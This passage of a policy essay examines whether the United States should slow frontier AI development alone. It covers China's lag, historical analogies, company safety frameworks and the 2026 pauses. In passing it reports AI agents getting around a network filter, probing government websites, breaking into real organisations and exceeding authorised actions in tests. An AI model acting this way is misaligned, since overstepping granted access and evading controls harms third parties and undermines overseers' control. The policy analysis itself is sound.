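Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, does not dispute that there is a race, but he questions whether dropping safety rules would help anyone win it. He calls the policy of dropping them to get ahead the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that winning adds more security than careless development takes away.

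His evidence against a lasting lead is out of date. On a website where users compare the answers of competing models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. Part of this narrowing came from real progress in China. But two models that get nearly every question right will score about the same on any exam, and the harder tests of October 2026 again showed a clear American lead.

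The second assumption is about cost, and Abiri draws mainly on other industries. Median review times for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let the regulator charge companies fees. Firms in a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision got authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual. These are good reasons to give a regulator enough staff and clear deadlines. But they compare one kind of review with another, and a developer who objects to any review will want a comparison with no review at all. Abiri also gives an example of expensive regulation, the Dodd-Frank Act, which reformed American banking after the 2008 financial crisis and added more than $50 billion a year to banks' expenses.

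China provides a closer comparison. Regulators there held back Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot for about six months while they finished a mandatory assessment. Once companies knew what paperwork to submit, most of the leading Chinese models passed within weeks. This shows that a new regulatory system can delay releases by half a year at first, which is most of the lead that McGuire attributes to the United States.

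Alexander estimates the cost of AI regulation directly. The American bills he examined would make the largest companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether a model can attack infrastructure or help to make biological weapons, and report the results. He estimates that two nonprofits that do such testing spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allows $25 million for a company to do its own. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the testing would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. With the total at 2 per cent, an American company that could have trained a model 10 times the size of China's best could instead train one about 9.8 times the size.

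Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of time to the lead, a 2 per cent cost shortens it by three to six days. Even if his estimate is ten times too low, the loss is one to two months.

The calculation covers only the financial cost of rules. A law that held every new model for three months of testing could delay each release by three months, however rich the company was, and pacing is meant to slow development. So Alexander has a strong case that the United States can require testing and disclosure without waiting for China. How much it can slow development without losing its lead depends on how quickly China would catch up, which his figures don't establish.

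### The reply from people who expect a decisive advantage

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley still believe that whoever is first in AI will gain a permanent advantage. The technology investor Marc Andreessen, arguing against AI safety regulation, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Andreessen has a financial interest in light regulation, but people who want more regulation share some of his fear. Anthropic maintains that democracies must lead in AI because the countries that lead can shape its rules and norms.

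The serious version of this reply depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Amodei writes that this is starting to happen across the industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers follow the same path six months apart. If capability on some scale doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. Arbel and Tokson answer that competitors will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. In this example the follower catches up six months later, but the leader has had those six months to use an enormous advantage.

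Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth would be so fast. Each gain in performance now takes several times as much compute, and they expect hardware, factories and electricity to slow progress even if research is automated. They also doubt that a large advantage in AI would be decisive in war, because many of China's nuclear weapons are not connected to any network that an AI system could attack. These doubts are reasonable, though nobody has measured the effect.

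Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, offer a reply that doesn't depend on a decisive moment. They agree that the race has no finish line, and conclude that the United States must be ahead all the time. They compare it to the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Neither country could win for good, but each feared that a few years of weakness would invite an attack. They argue that if China caught up in AI for a while and didn't expect that to last, Xi might see a closing window to act against Taiwan. They compare this with Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941, though the parallel isn't evidence about Chinese plans. Their argument supports staying ahead, but it doesn't rule out a regulation that delays American developers by a week.

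If Chinese leaders thought that an American company was about to build a system that could disarm them, they might strike first. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes possible attacks on data centres, or Chinese action against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips. The more decisive the advantage such a system seems to offer, the more the United States gains by showing that it isn't about to seize that advantage. Restraint can show this only if China can see it, as the history of biological weapons shows.

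### Biological weapons: the treaty spread and the restraint didn't

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both kept stocks of biological weapons. Britain proposed a treaty to ban them in July 1969. The Soviet Union objected because it wanted a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons.

On 25 November 1969, without waiting for an international agreement, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons entirely, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He asked for nothing in return. His government had concluded that germs were slow and unreliable weapons, that American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that a cheap weapon of mass killing would help poor countries more than rich ones.

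The Soviet Union dropped its objection in March 1971. It and the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, the day it opened for signature, and the treaty came into force in March 1975. Nixon's decision was probably not the only cause, but it removed any suspicion that the Americans wanted a treaty to keep an advantage. Judged by signatures, going first looked like a success in 1975.

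By then the Soviet Union was already cheating. In 1973, a year after signing, its leaders created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. It became the core of a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

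The convention made this easy. It provided no inspectors, unlike the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat and later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. The United States had destroyed its weapons and put scientists out of work, but this did not reassure the people who most needed to be convinced.

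The same could happen with embedded evaluators. An American inspector at an American company may satisfy Congress, but a Chinese official has little reason to trust that inspector's findings.

Nixon could also risk being wrong about Soviet intentions, because nuclear weapons still protected the United States when the Soviet Union cheated. People who expect a decisive advantage from AI think the United States would have no such protection if it held back and China secretly didn't.

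### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs to push deodorant and hairspray out of cans, cool refrigerators and make foam. American consumers soon began avoiding the sprays, and some companies changed their products before any law required it.

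In March 1978 the American government banned CFCs in spray cans starting that October, exempting a few uses such as medical inhalers. The ban was cheap to obey, because other gases such as butane cost less than CFCs, and pumps and roll-on sticks needed no gas. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans, while the European Community agreed only to cut its use in sprays by 30 per cent.

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foam and cleaning fluids, and a US plan to restrict those uses stalled in the early 1980s. DuPont, an American company and the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes because nobody would pay more for them without a rule. World production fell for several years and then rose again. Only a few like-minded countries had followed the American example, and only for the use that was easiest to give up.

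British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after governments signed a framework treaty with no binding cuts. American companies then expected stricter rules at home whatever other countries did, and they preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors. In September 1986 DuPont said it would support international limits. It thought substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

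Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze production of the main CFCs and then halved it over about ten years, with extra time for poorer countries. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out would lose customers rather than gain them. DuPont promised in March 1988 to stop making CFCs altogether. In 1990 the members agreed on a complete phase-out and a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

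The domestic ban showed that substitutes worked for sprays, rather than persuading the world by its moral force. The prospect of more American rules turned the largest producer from an opponent of a treaty into a supporter. American AI companies might change in the same way, because a company that must pay for testing at home has a commercial reason to want its competitors abroad to pay too.

The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares AI and political institutions to two hobbits trying to hurry Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. An AI treaty that took as long as the Protocol would arrive in the late 2030s. That is a reason to start in the United States, where the first rules could come sooner, though the rest might not follow in time.

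### When restraint spreads, and whether AI qualifies

Other countries followed the American lead when they gave up little by doing so, cheating was easy to detect, and staying out brought penalties. A few countries copied the spray can ban, which met only the first condition. The Montreal Protocol met all three, and every country joined. The Biological Weapons Convention required the United States to give up little, but members could cheat without being detected and countries that stayed out faced no penalty.

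Only some rules for AI meet the condition of being cheap. Testing for dangerous abilities costs around 1 per cent of training if Alexander is right, and a Chinese company could do the same at a similar price. Rules that slow the frontier fail the condition, because an army or a company has no substitute for a more capable model in the way that butane was a substitute for CFCs. People could keep using existing models, which would reduce the loss but not remove it. The history of CFCs gives some reason for hope, since DuPont looked hard for substitutes only when it expected rules. Regulation might likewise push AI developers to find safer methods that sacrifice little capability, but nobody can promise that such methods exist.

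Compliance is only partly visible. A government can count chips and see large data centres from above, and the tags that Alexander describes would show more. But the same building can train a new model or serve customers with an old one, and these uses look much alike from outside. CFCs are far easier to monitor because they end up in the air. In 2018 scientists at monitoring stations reported that one banned CFC was disappearing more slowly than expected, and a year later they traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions then fell. This partly supports the National Institute for Public Policy, since factories in China had broken the rules. It also suggests that China's conduct under an agreement depends a good deal on whether other countries can catch violations.

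AI comes closest to meeting the third condition, because the United States could withhold chips as the penalty. But the Montreal Protocol's trade measures worked on countries outside it because the measures ended when a country joined. The chip controls on China have no such provision. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", because the chips would strengthen a competitor that might later break its word. This would preserve the American advantage in compute, but Washington would have to find another way to reward China for signing.

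## Whether American companies keep the limits they set themselves

An American company's limit can serve as a model for others only if the company keeps it when doing so becomes expensive. Most of these limits are in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says in advance what it will do if its models become dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them.

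### What a safety framework contains

A framework starts from a capability threshold, which describes a dangerous ability that a model might gain. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. The company tests its strongest models for such abilities, and once a model has them, certain safeguards must be in place. The safeguards for this threshold include programs that screen requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the screening, and precautions against theft of the model's weights.

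OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. The second rule makes sense because a model can do damage before release. In the Hugging Face attack, about 95 per cent of the agents were running an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight to the legal risks of slowing down together.

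Company insiders make nearly all the decisions under these rules. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, executives can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the precautions are adequate. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. An independent reviewer must examine the company's risk report only if the report covers a very advanced model and leaves out a lot of important information.

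### The clauses about competitors

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next danger level, according to GovAI. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the continuation claim applied to rival companies instead of rival countries. In the new policy, Anthropic still lists practices that every frontier developer should follow, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

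Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

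In the second situation, Anthropic has "strong evidence that all competitors" with a highly capable model, or about to have one, "are able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained". Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. For now, it counts a model as highly capable if the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

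The first clause closely resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes precautions only as far as its lead allows. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this clause will rarely apply. The second clause applies only if every competitor is careful, so one careless company, Chinese or American, releases Anthropic from it. The most likely situation is probably that several developers are near the frontier and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic has not promised any delay in that case. If it goes ahead partly because its competitors are dangerous anyway, it must publicly explain how it compares with them and get its board's approval.

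When OpenAI announced the second version of its framework, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier AI developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

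OpenAI may loosen its limits only after a rival has released a model, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay can lapse as soon as Anthropic believes a rival is close. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met its conditions, and the condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Once a dangerous model is on the market, a second one may add little to the total danger, so a company can often say truthfully that its own release makes little difference.

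Anthropic's change of policy angered some people who had relied on the old promise. A commenter on the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change "massive" and argued that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so. In Anthropic's defence, it had always said it would revise the policy, and a conditional promise it means to keep is worth more than an unconditional one it would abandon under pressure. Still, Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause after only two years and five months, before it ever had to choose between pausing and letting careless rivals overtake it. By 8 July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, which still has an appendix on competitors.

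A Chinese developer could adopt the same appendix without slowing down, since it has no lead and no strong evidence that all its American competitors are safe. If every developer adopted it, the second clause would bind them all once each had such evidence about the others. Nobody would be bound before then, so verification matters as much between companies as between governments.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

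On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of American AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The next day, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, noted that the number had risen to 1,224 and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies.

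The letter's signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Investors add to the pressure. About 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

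The stops that did happen followed accidents. According to Holland & Knight, after the Hugging Face attack in July OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, and stopped work on its next Astra model. Axios reported on 18 August that the pause in training for models meant for release had lasted two weeks. OpenAI says it held its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, so the pause can have delayed it by a few weeks at most.

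OpenAI paused again in late September. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. The second pause was broader than the first and covered other training, testing and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It was releasing models in November, but that doesn't show when training restarted.

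Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This was stronger restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI gave up a product it had already built.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise). A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

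Most information about the length and extent of these pauses comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders can see that a model hasn't been released, but not whether a data centre is training it. The pauses are good evidence that American companies will stop briefly when their own systems misbehave. The companies have commercial reasons to do so, because an agent that attacks strangers' computers is a bad product and invites lawsuits. A harder test would be whether they would hold back a model that worked well and sold well but was dangerous in other people's hands.

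American companies have a mixed record of keeping the limits they set themselves. In April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, according to Freedom Bunker. The government then intervened. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Fortune (2026) reported. Washington could therefore hold up a model without a new law, and President Trump has since cited this power as an argument against passing one. He said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*.

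### Amodei's first essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: the Hugging Face attack, and AI's growing part in building its own successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. He thinks every frontier developer should act as though the attack had happened to it.

He proposed three steps. First, embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The steps don't have to happen in that order.

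Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which is about inspection and doesn't limit its speed. The other two steps depend on other people. Anthropic still wants democracies to keep their lead over China. The third step would require the cooperation of Chinese officials, who objected to the part of the essay about holding China back.

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models so far. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker. That is a fair reading of the essay, which said that progress would still seem fast. But Amodei had not said how fast would be too fast, so nobody could tell from these releases whether Anthropic had kept its word.

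METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, came closest to measuring the speed. In November it found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Most of the acceleration may have come before the essay, so the finding doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, which shows how much outsiders depend on the company's cooperation.

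### Part 2 and the six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, begins with the "Race to the Top", Amodei's theory of how one company can improve a whole industry. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

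Dario Amodei's theory is that a leading AI company can set an example its rivals will follow. His best example is embedded evaluators, which OpenAI promised within a day to match. But thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. He also argues that the theory doesn't justify trying to be first, since Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company in second place can still set an example.

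The essay then turns to legislation. Amodei wants a law that applies only to frontier developers and rests on five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks when they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed tester would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
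3. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable new model could not help to build the next one for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model above certain capability levels if its safety had not improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he leaves the levels to an expert agency.

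Only the fourth principle contains a number. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, and to give people time to study each new model. How much it slows a company depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did. During a wait of *W* days, the company does work with the old model that would have taken *W*/*k* days with the new one, so the wait sets the company back *W*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

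If the new model speeds up research by a fifth, a 90-day wait sets the company back 15 days. The setback is 45 days if the model doubles the speed and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule slows a company little while people still do most of the work and most once AI has taken it over, which is what Amodei wants from it.

The delay recurs with each big advance. Two such models a year, each doubling the speed of research, would set an American developer back about three months a year. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the rule could use up a six-month lead in two years if Chinese developers had no such rule and did not slow down.

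Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the rule. It is testing a 14-day wait, which sets research back by a week if a new model doubles the speed of research and by just over two days if it increases it by a fifth. It also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company will use the time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic may extend the delay if its precautions aren't ready in January.

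Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow. It is holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A competitor deciding whether to slow down as well can't rely on an experiment that Anthropic may end at any time.

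Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. Critics suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting this as restraint. In late October, the company had already mentioned a postponement of more than a month in the prospectus for its public share sale, explaining it as protection against theft of the weights. The two accounts are compatible, since the essay also gives security as a reason, but Anthropic added the broader purpose of pacing later. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the delay itself is probably real. Anthropic's motives are much harder to check, though embedded evaluators might learn something about them.

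### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, a critic who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives, accepts much of Amodei's diagnosis. He thinks an unrestrained race between a few companies for customers and investors is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed new rules. It was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf thinks nobody should entrust him with so much power.

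The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the harsher charge that pacing would protect large companies from new ones that can't afford to comply. It also doubts the independence of the evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine says METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A reviewer with a contract of that size has a reason not to upset the client, whatever its staff intend. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei takes as his model, don't have this problem because they work for the state.

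Amodei agrees with part of this criticism. In Part 2 he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants a law because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. He would exempt smaller developers, let states add stricter rules, and keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obey the law. Someone who only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for these provisions. The waiting period would also fall on whoever had just trained a much better model, which for now is often Anthropic. Audits and evaluators, however, would cost a company with little revenue proportionally more, and a newcomer would have to pay for them once it reached the frontier.

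Putting the government in charge also has critics. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss how to make regulators trustworthy. thezvi, who supports the five principles, worries that the rules would be too easy to satisfy. A company determined to write a reassuring risk report could probably do so, and Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's law and another for its own decisions. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework for legal compliance in May, though it draws on the company's main one.

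Companies could slow down together without waiting for Congress, but American competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act bars competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow down as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. A law on joint research gives only partial protection. Competition law does not stop a company from slowing down by itself or copying a competitor's safety measure. But before slowing down, each company wants to know that the others will too, and promising this to each other could expose them all to an antitrust case.

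Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that fix prices or limit production usually claim to be serving the public. A speed limit set by Congress would avoid the problem, because companies could obey the law without having to agree on anything. Amodei also considers regulation the most effective method, because it covers companies that would never cooperate voluntarily.

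Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, responded to the September essay by telling other companies to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His example supports the claim that a company can act alone, but one voluntary delay gives competitors no assurance about Meta's next model. Google endorsed a slower pace in September, then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Part 2 was received coolly outside Anthropic.

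### The White House Accord and the Seoul commitments

Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), although NDTV Profit quoted Trump as calling it "morally binding".

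Under the accord, each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks them, and independent board members oversee the results. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

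The accord got Meta and xAI to accept outside checks, which Amodei's essay alone had not done. But it doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both pass while meeting very different standards. It also doesn't limit the speed of development or specify when a company must stop, which may explain why Zuckerberg could sign it without changing his mind about pacing.

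An older promise went further and had signatories outside the United States. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the main American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

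GovAI's figures, a rough check on the first promise, imply that 12 companies, including Anthropic, had frameworks when at least 16 had signed. By that count, at least four signatories had still not published a comparable framework a year after the deadline. Publication is the easiest part to keep and to check. It is much harder to find out whether a company followed its framework, because the company chose the thresholds and usually ran the tests.

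Anthropic's policy is now difficult to reconcile with its 2024 promise to stop. That promise made no exception for careless competitors, but in version 3.0 of the policy Anthropic says it can't follow its strictest recommendations alone. It may still be complying with the letter of the Seoul text, which lets each signatory decide what counts as an intolerable risk. Z.ai can also decide this for itself, and could also argue that it can't follow strict limits alone.

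## Whether Chinese developers would continue at the same speed

The case against American developers holding back alone depends on how quickly Chinese developers would catch up. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". A short lead isn't enough to make that case, because a month of American delay shortens the lead by a full month only if Chinese developers keep advancing as fast as before.

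### How far behind China is

Researchers usually measure the Chinese lag by how long ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does today. The blogger scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model. Officials need the forward-looking gap to judge how a slowdown would affect the American lead, but nobody can observe it. Estimating it requires assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI helps researchers, and people disagree about all of these.

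Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one score, has tracked the backward-looking gap since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Even within a single year, the gap depends on which models are compared. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, four months after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0. But OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, and three leading Chinese models released that autumn, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, all fell short of it, although the last of them came out more than seven months after o3.

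The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gives Qwen3 a range of 141.9 to 148.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a range of 141.8 to 146.1, so Qwen3 may not have caught up in July. The best American score in these data rose a little under one point a month between March 2023 and November 2025. At that rate, an error of three points changes the estimated lag by more than three months.

Other estimates differ partly because they compare different things. Epoch dates a model by its public release. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, a figure that is the author's personal estimate.

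Some researchers compare only open-weight models with the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. This method leaves out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's largest ones, so it can make China look further behind than it is. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese and open-weight models lag the frontier by around eight months.

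A single test can fail to show any gap between American and Chinese models. Within hours of its release, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to take first place on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, and NDTV reported that Sacks concluded America couldn't risk slowing down. McGuire looked at the same model and still estimated that China was six to eight months behind. He also told Froman that China was becoming more reliant on American technology to stay even that close.

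The newest evidence suggests that the gap has stopped shrinking and may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It warns that the lag could reach nine months, because Chinese companies now find it harder to rent American chips abroad and to distil American models. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 12 points in October and by 18 after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. A single release can change the gap that much, so one Chinese release could reverse much of the increase. A lag of six to eight months between public models fits most of these findings.

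### What the lag would be without American help

The ChinaTalk analysis examines what would happen to Chinese AI if American AI slowed down. It starts from the premise that the American lead is smaller than the difference in compute would predict. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

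The arithmetic behind this is simple if each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is then worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours can say that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as four times as many chips would. (Alexander's figure of one to two years for a tenfold advantage implies that a doubling is worth somewhat more.)

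IFP's estimate assumes that the past relationship between compute and capability still holds, and that it applies to a company's whole stock of chips as well as to a single training run. It also relies on limited evidence about distillation, including experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model. Results from small models may not carry over to frontier models.

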